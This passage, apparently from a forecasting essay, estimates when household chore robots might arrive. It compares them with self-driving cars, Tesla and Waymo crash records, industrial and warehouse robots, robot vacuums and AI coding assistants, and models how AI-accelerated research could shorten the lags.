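This floor depends partly on the model, since a larger network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours. A floor in this kind of error also doesn't imply a floor in crashes, because even a perfect driver would not follow exactly the same path as the person in the recording.

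More worryingly, the model left the road about once a kilometre in simulation, on two motorway routes with little traffic, and increasing the training data beyond 256 hours did not help. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 30,000 hours and also found a power law for prediction error but not for closed-loop driving. In contrast, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that collisions in simulation fell roughly as a power of the amount of data. The studies used different models and simulators, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

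Prediction error is a poor guide to safety. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2026) compared three driving models in 151 unusual scenes. Trained reviewers judged whether each model's path added a danger that was absent from the expert driver's path. The model with the lowest average error added one in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the model with the highest error. Error can mislead because a path that is half a metre off may be harmless or may lead into a cyclist, depending on the side. The reviewers counted every plausible danger, so the percentages are not crash rates.

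Simulated driving scores have limits too. *DriveZero* (2026) describes the first end-to-end model to outscore the human driver on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark. But its recorded traffic does not react to the car, and Sun and colleagues warn that a model can score at human level and still fail dangerously.

More data therefore makes a model better at imitating people and often better at driving in simulation. None of these studies measured how quickly more data reduces crashes on real roads, so nobody can yet use them to calculate how long the next nine of reliability will take.

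### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla is the best real-world test of the objection because it relies on cameras and an end-to-end network. In the seven months after Tesla's robotaxis launched in Austin in June 2025, they had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, with safety monitors aboard (Fortune, 2026). Waymo had one every 98,600 miles with nobody aboard to intervene, according to TechSpot. The comparison is rough because these counts include minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused.

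Tesla began running some cars without monitors in January 2026, but had only one such car in mid-March (Electrek, *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car*, 2026). It then expanded the unsupervised service to Dallas and Houston (Basenor, *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*). By 20 August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026).

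Tesla's mileage without monitors grew from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. It had reached 3.3 million by October, and by November Tesla was operating without monitors in eight cities.

In July, Tesla's AI chief said the first 380,000 of these miles had produced "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Even if that meant no injuries, by the rule of three those miles would show only that Tesla's cars have fewer than one injury crash every 127,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have one about every 265,000 miles. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it matches them, and over 14 million without a serious one to show that it matches them on serious crashes.

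The news since then has been less favourable. Tesla launched a service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in September, and the cars had eight crashes in the first two months, according to Loynds (2026), *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. We can't calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles driven in the latest federal data.

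Tesla first put cars on the road without monitors about two years after it released FSD 12. Google's project took more than eight years to reach the same stage, which fits Levine's claim that a later start is a better one. However, Tesla had already spent about a decade on driver assistance and had millions of customers' cars to learn from. Its safety record is still too short to show that end-to-end learning helps a company handle the long tail sooner.

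### Entering new cities

End-to-end learning should help most in places a company has not prepared, since a model that has learned to drive in general does not need new rules for each city. In 2025, Wayve took test cars through dozens of cities on three continents. In 2024, XPeng and Huawei made city driving assistance available across China without relying on detailed maps.

These systems spread far faster than any robotaxi, but a person was responsible for the driving. Their rapid spread is therefore good evidence that learned models can drive in new places, but weak evidence of how reliably they do so. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han et al., 2025) also warns that end-to-end models can do worse in a new city, and that adding a language model does not necessarily prevent this.

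Waymo's expansion is more relevant because its cars have no driver. Waymo took just over five years to expand to its first five metropolitan areas and less than nine months to add the next ten, or about 26 days each. It had hoped to go even faster, and in February Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to add 20 cities during the year.

Waymo credits part of its progress to using fewer, larger models that learn from all its cities at once. But it also had more money, more cars and simpler permit rules in most of the new states, and it still maps each city in detail before launching. A robot maker might see a similar pattern, still needing years for the first building but only days for the hundredth.

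### Common sense in strange situations

Levine expects common sense to help robots in situations they cannot practise. On The Peterman Pod he gave the example of a driver coming upon a fire engine and traffic cones. Even someone who has never seen such a scene knows to slow down and not drive through the cones. A model trained on internet data should be able to respond the same way. Engineers would then not have to collect examples of every strange event, which would shorten the long tail.

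Waymo uses a vision-language model for this purpose, for example to interpret a police officer's hand signals. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) finds that such models are good at high-level reasoning but too slow to control a car and too weak at judging space. Waymo therefore uses their output as hints for the faster network.

The hints have not been enough to prevent serious mistakes. Waymo described this system in December 2025, and the flood and construction-zone failures came the following spring. We don't know how many other strange scenes the cars handled well because of the vision-language model, so it may still be useful.

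Other models have also performed poorly in rare events. NVIDIA designed its Alpamayo models to reason about unusual driving situations. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), two of these models collided in 59% and 61% of simulated rare events, which included work zones and uncommon vehicles. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 17 or 18 events, so the true rates could be quite different, but the models were clearly far from reliable.

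Common sense should help household robots more than cars, because a robot can usually pause to query a slow model. It will only do so if it detects that something is wrong.

### The software around the model

Agia argues in a thesis that experience with self-driving cars shows that reliability in rare situations comes from combining the model with monitoring, testing and other safeguards. In Agia's view, choosing a particular type of model or adding more data is not enough on its own.

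One such safeguard is Sentinel, Agia's software for spotting inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress. A robot's policy typically plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel compares the overlapping parts, and if they keep differing sharply, the robot is probably behaving erratically. A vision-language model also checks video of the robot for progress, which catches cases where the plans are consistent but the robot is not getting the task done. Engineers set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, so they do not need examples of each failure.

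Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. If every alarm led to a safe stop, undetected failures would fall about 33-fold, or by one and a half nines. But the robot still wouldn't have finished the job, and someone might have to help it.

Waymo has built far more of this kind of software. Another model, called the Critic, reviews millions of road miles a week and finds bad driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model and tests it in simulation before release. The company says no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles with nobody at the wheel, because a safety driver may unconsciously prevent the situations the software most needs to learn from.

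Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it has more of those miles than anyone else in the United States. Still, Waymo is the most successful driverless company, and it kept the safeguards when it replaced many of its hand-built parts with learned models. The thin stack Levine describes is realistic for a first robot product, but probably not for a robot that people trust near a stove.

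### The early years and the tail

A better starting point could shorten two parts of the lag. Google completed its ten routes in 2010, Waymo tested with an empty driver's seat in 2017, and it grew past ten metropolitan areas in 2026. Roughly speaking, the company spent the first seven years making the car good enough to try without a driver, and the next nine dealing with rare failures, proving safety and expanding.

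If modern tools cut the first seven years to two but leave the other nine unchanged, the lag falls from 16 years to 11. If they also halve those nine, it falls to six and a half. The first saving seems likely because robot makers no longer have to invent modern perception, and their models can already do many chores in demonstrations.

The second saving is plausible but much less certain. Engineers using hand-written rules often have to fix one kind of situation at a time, whereas retraining a general model can fix many related kinds at once, which would greatly reduce the work in the long tail. But retraining can also fail to remove a known fault, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests. And proving a machine safe takes the same number of miles or hours whether people wrote its software or a network learned it.

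The best evidence that end-to-end learning makes the driving record out of date would be a failure rate that keeps falling quickly as a machine gains experience on the same tasks in the same places. Waymo has not published such a record for its current model. In Physical Intelligence's experiments, practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. Nobody has yet shown that further practice keeps halving it, but if it did, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% after about seven halvings, which could take months.

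## Other comparisons, and the forecasts that follow

A forecaster could also compare general-purpose robots with technologies other than self-driving cars. These took from three to about twenty years to go from demonstration to wide use, so the choice of reference class can move the forecast by more than a decade.

### Industrial arms and robot vacuums

In 1961, General Motors put the first industrial robot to work lifting hot metal from a die-casting machine in New Jersey, according to Assembly's *Global automotive industry employs one million robots*. Autodesk's *The history of industrial robots, from single taskmaster to self-teacher* reports that American factories had about 200 robots in 1970 and nearly 4,000 in 1980. These robots repeated fixed movements in places built for them, so a long tail of rare situations cannot explain why it took 19 years to get from one working robot to thousands.

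Factories now use 5 million industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 in 2025. There is still only about one robot for every 66 manufacturing workers worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association (*New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal*, 2026). As a reference class, industrial robots support Brooks's view that hardware spreads slowly even after it works.

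Robot vacuums spread faster than self-driving cars. Electrolux showed a prototype on British television in 1996 and began selling one in 2001. The Roomba followed in 2002 and passed a million sales in late 2004, eight years after the Electrolux prototype. Like a general household robot, a vacuum has to work in homes nobody has prepared for it, but its failures do little harm because it can clean a missed corner the next day.

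It also avoids nearly all manipulation. After 24 years and 55 million machines, the cleaning robots from the Roomba's maker still do little except clean floors. Their history is good evidence that people will buy an imperfect household robot, but it doesn't support the idea that a narrow product grows into a general one.

### Amazon's carriers and Amazon's arms

Amazon has deployed robots that carry things and robots that grasp them, so its warehouses show how much harder grasping is when the owner and the money available are the same. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots lift whole shelves and bring them to workers. Amazon had more than 520,000 of these robots by 2022, and its total for all types passed a million in June 2025, according to BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines*. The shelf-carrying robots follow floor markers in areas that people seldom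 enter. Amazon counts robots as helping with 75% of customer orders, but a person may still pick, check and pack the item.

Robot arms that pick single items have taken longer. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person can do a harder version of the task at about 400 items an hour, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). The 2016 winner reached about 100 an hour, but *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) still called general manipulation an open problem.

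Ten years after the first challenge, *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) described an Amazon robot that had put more than 500,000 items onto crowded fabric shelves in a working warehouse. BTW Media reports that it averaged 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The robot succeeded in just over 85% of attempts, hardly better than the 2015 robot, but it handled a far greater variety of items. Many of its failures also only caused a delay, because the item stayed in the gripper for another try.

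Amazon reached that speed by building special hardware. The gripper has conveyor belts on its two fingers and a thin metal plank that pushes other items aside, while a second machine holds back the elastic bands across the shelf. A person checks each item and feeds three of these robots. A decade of work produced a robot that does one job quickly with a person's help.

The companion robot, which takes items off the shelves, succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts in a trial that ran until March 2025. But its software declined many requests, so it completed only 71.5% of the requests it received. A forecaster who reads only the 90.9% figure would overestimate how much work the robot takes over.

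Packages are easier to grasp than loose items. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amazon's Robin arms were handling up to 6 million packages a day by 2023. But only several thousand of Amazon's more than one million robots in October 2026 were arms that handle goods, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026.

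Unlike the driving comparison, this class also includes a failure. In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### AI coding assistants

Levine prefers to compare robots with AI coding assistants. He told Patel that early assistants would try to complete a function and get perhaps half of it right, and that programmers gave them bigger jobs as they improved. He expects a robot to start by making coffee and later run the whole coffee shop.

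GitHub previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021 and began selling it a year later. By 2024 most developers in Stack Overflow's annual survey used AI tools, so the tools took about three years to become widely used.

Coding assistants were useful early because a programmer could check their work and discard the bad parts. A person can check a folded shirt too, but Levine himself sees limits to the comparison. Asked on The Peterman Pod why robots might not arrive in under ten years, he said that people can keep rewording a request to a chatbot until it works, whereas a robot is most valuable when nobody has to supervise it. Software also spreads by download, while someone has to build, deliver and repair every robot.

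Rapid adoption can also leave people doing most of the work. Patel estimated in 2025 that AI companies earned $20 billion to $30 billion a year, less than a thousandth of the value of all knowledge work. He asked Levine whether robots would do a similar share of physical work in five years, and Levine declined to give a percentage.

The table compares these classes with driving. "Routine use" means regular work for customers or in a company's own operations.

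| Technology | Start of the count | Years to routine use | Years to wide use | Feature shared with a household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | Not yet, after 19 | Acts in an open physical world |
| Industrial arms | First factory job, 1961 | 0 | 19 | Moves objects |
| Robot vacuums | Prototype, 1996 | 5 | 8 | Works in ordinary homes |
| Warehouse carriers | Amazon buys Kiva, 2012 | 0 | 10 | Needs a large fleet and people to maintain it |
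| Arms that pick single items | First picking challenge, 2015 | 10 | Not yet, after 11 | Touches many kinds of object |
| AI coding assistants | Copilot preview, 2021 | 1 | 3 | Starts from a general AI model |

### Matching robots to the driving milestones

To apply the driving lag, a forecaster first has to match a robot demonstration to a driving one. Figure's September 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes is the closest match for the Urban Challenge. In both tests, the machines had to complete whole tasks without human help, and only full completions counted. The results were also similar, with six of the 11 cars finishing and the robots passing 56% of their trials. However, the comparison overstates the robots' ability, because each of their trials lasted minutes while the cars drove for hours.

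Google's ten routes would correspond to a robot doing about half a day of mixed chores without help in each of ten homes. No robot has done this. Google finished its routes three years after the Urban Challenge, so a robot on the same schedule would do this in 2029.

The counterpart of Waymo's 2020 launch near Phoenix would be a chore service that anyone in one metropolitan area can order, with no operator in the home and remote staff on call. The service could offer only a fixed list of chores, just as Waymo offers trips only within its service area. A robot that runs a whole household alone is a much harder goal, comparable to a car that can drive anywhere in any weather, which nobody has built.

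Waymo launched 13 years after the Urban Challenge and expanded past ten metropolitan areas 19 years after it. Adding those lags to 2026 gives 2039 for a chore service in one area and 2045 for ten. The table shows how the 2039 date changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Lag in years | Chore service in one area |
|---|---|---|
| Same lag as driving | 13 | 2039 |
| Robots may use about three times as much remote help as Waymo | 12 | 2038 |
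| Better tools cut seven years of development to two | 8 | 2034 |
| Harmless chores need three fewer nines | 7 | 2033 |
| Better tools and harmless chores together | 4 | 2030 |

The forecast date changes most when failures are less serious, because the robot can then be less reliable. Rivière and Denain think that a robot costing about $20,000 could find a large consumer market if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability, whereas a robotaxi needs several more nines of reliability. At Karpathy's rough rate of two years per nine, needing three fewer nines would shorten the timeline by six years, though the rate could be quite different for laundry.

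Better tools might save five years, but that overlaps with the saving from harmless chores, because a robot that doesn't have to be as reliable leaves less work for the tools to speed up. The last row therefore starts from the eight-year lag with better tools and assumes that harmless chores halve it.

Counting robots that get remote human help changes the forecast little, because the 2020 driving milestone already allows such help. Weave's laundry robot uses about 3.4 times as much human time per hour as a Waymo car. Accepting that much help lowers the reliability requirement by about half a nine, or one year of progress. A forecaster who excludes machines that get remote help has no completed driving lag to apply, because self-driving cars still rely on it.

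### Combining the classes

The forecast below is illustrative, and its weights are judgements. It gives 40% of the weight to driving and 35% to arms that pick single items, the two classes that share the most with household robots. Vacuums get 15% and coding assistants 10%. Industrial arms and warehouse carriers get no weight because their counts start with machines already in service.

The lags to routine use are 13, 10, 5 and 1 years. None of them will repeat exactly, so the forecast uses a lognormal distribution around each one, with an 80% chance that the actual lag is between half and twice as long. Counting from September 2026, the weighted mixture of these distributions gives a median of 2036 for a chore service in one metropolitan area, with an 80% range from 2028 to 2048.

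The median depends on the weights, moving from 2039 with all the weight on driving to 2027 with all of it on coding assistants. Keeping the original weights but using the shorter driving lag from better tools gives 2034. Adding a 10% chance that nobody ever launches such a service would move the median to 2037 and remove the upper end of the range. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing what someone has to believe to expect household robots very soon or very late.

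### Published forecasts

In 2025, Levine gave a median forecast of five years, or 2030, for a robot far more capable than that chore service requires. He described telling it to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and ask every Monday what to buy, and then leaving it to work for six months or a year. His date is as early as the one in the most favourable row of the table above, which covers only harmless chores in one area.

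He was less specific on The Peterman Pod in 2026. He said robots for structured work might be arriving "now or next year", while those for less structured places were a few years away but "probably not like a decade". He thinks dates are hard to forecast because robotics has not reached the stage where adding data and computing power brings predictable gains. He would consider it a major milestone if a robot in an unfamiliar place kept improving from its own experience until it was practically reliable, instead of levelling off at around 50%.

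His short-term forecast has done well so far. In September 2025 he hoped that within one or two years a robot would be competently doing a job people wanted done. In 2026 a robot running his company's model was folding clothes in a laundromat.

Brooks's *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* forecasts that robots will still have poor dexterity beyond 2036, which does not rule out a service limited to towels and toys. His older predictions conflict with Levine's more directly. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale no earlier than 2030 at a high price and no earlier than 2035 at an affordable one. In mid-2026 he thought both dates might be too early because he knew of no laboratory demonstration in a realistically messy home. Figure's later test weakens that argument, though Figure scored three chores rather than the ability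 to get around any house.

The International Federation of Robotics is also doubtful. Its *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy* rules out mass adoption of humanoids in factories or private homes in the near and medium term. The federation expects AI to spread widely in conventional industrial robots within five to ten years. It represents companies that make those robots, so it has an interest in this view, but the forecast also fits the history of industrial arms.

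Public forecasts fall between Levine's and Brooks's. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 53 people gave a median date of August 2032 for a reliable and general household robot, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. They expected a robot that can change nappies in July 2041. The nine-year gap makes sense, because a mistake with a baby is far more serious than one with a towel. In a separate prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, the probability of a general household robot before 2030 was 49%.

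Forecasts for easier milestones have become more optimistic. In about October 2025, Metaculus showed a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The chance had risen to 74% in a 2026 version of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*. A cheap robot that learns some tasks may still be unable to run a home, so the rise is only weak evidence about Levine's date.

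Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which drew 23 forecasters, predicted sales of about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. That is roughly a quarter of the 13 million American homes that one humanoid company's chief executive expects to reach by 2030.

### What AI labour could speed up

All the lags above come from periods when people did nearly all the engineering. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up research therefore expect future lags to be shorter. Karpathy estimated that AI agents would need about a decade to work properly, based on his 15 years of experience and the expectation that progress would continue at a similar rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that AI was already accelerating AI research, so it seemed "rather crazy" to expect the next ten years to resemble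 the last ten.

This objection is strong for software. Between 2007 and 2020, engineers wrote driving code by hand, searched through recordings for failures, labelled images and built simulators. AI now writes much of that kind of software and can also review recordings and invent test situations. AI systems doing research might even have found better computer vision methods sooner, though they would still have needed chips fast enough to run them.

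Other parts of the delay depended on events outside the computer. No programmer, human or AI, could have known how Waymo's cars would behave in a flood before they encountered one. Waymo also had to drive its miles, build depots and persuade riders and officials to trust it. Even in 2026, with AI tools widely available, Waymo took four weeks after stopping freeway driving to start installing a fix.

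If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

new lag = old lag × (1 − s + s / k)

Waymo took 13 years to reach its public launch, and the first ten passed before it tested a car with an empty driver's seat. Much of those ten years went into software, but they also included test driving and waiting for better hardware. A reasonable guess for s is therefore 60%, and a cautious one is 30%.

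| Speed-up of the affected work | Lag if AI affects 60% of it | Lag if AI affects 30% of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 years | 13 years |
| 3 times | 7.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 10 times | 6.0 years | 9.5 years |
| Unlimited | 5.2 years | 9.1 years |

The share of the work that AI can speed up matters more than how much AI speeds it up. Raising the speedup from threefold to tenfold saves less than two years, because the work AI doesn't affect soon takes up most of the time.

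That share could be larger for robots doing harmless chores. A thousand robots can gather a thousand hours of experience in an hour, and if their mistakes do little harm, a company can let them practise without someone supervising each one. Self-driving cars could also gather miles in parallel, but each test car needed a paid safety driver. A company with enough money can therefore shorten testing more easily for laundry robots than it could for cars.

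Hardware development is harder to speed up. A test rig that closes a robot hand once a second can reach 400,000 grasps in under five days, but it will not show how months of steam, grit and dropped pans affect the joints. Factories have to make the hands, committees have to agree on safety standards, and insurers will want records of safe operation in real homes. AI can help with the design and paperwork, but it cannot shorten the time robots must operate to produce those records.

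If AI tripled the speed of 60% of the work, the lag for driving would shorten to 7.8 years and the lag for picking arms to 6. The median for the chore service would then move from 2036 to late 2032, with the other lags and the weights unchanged. If AI could speed up only 30% of the work, the median would be 2034.
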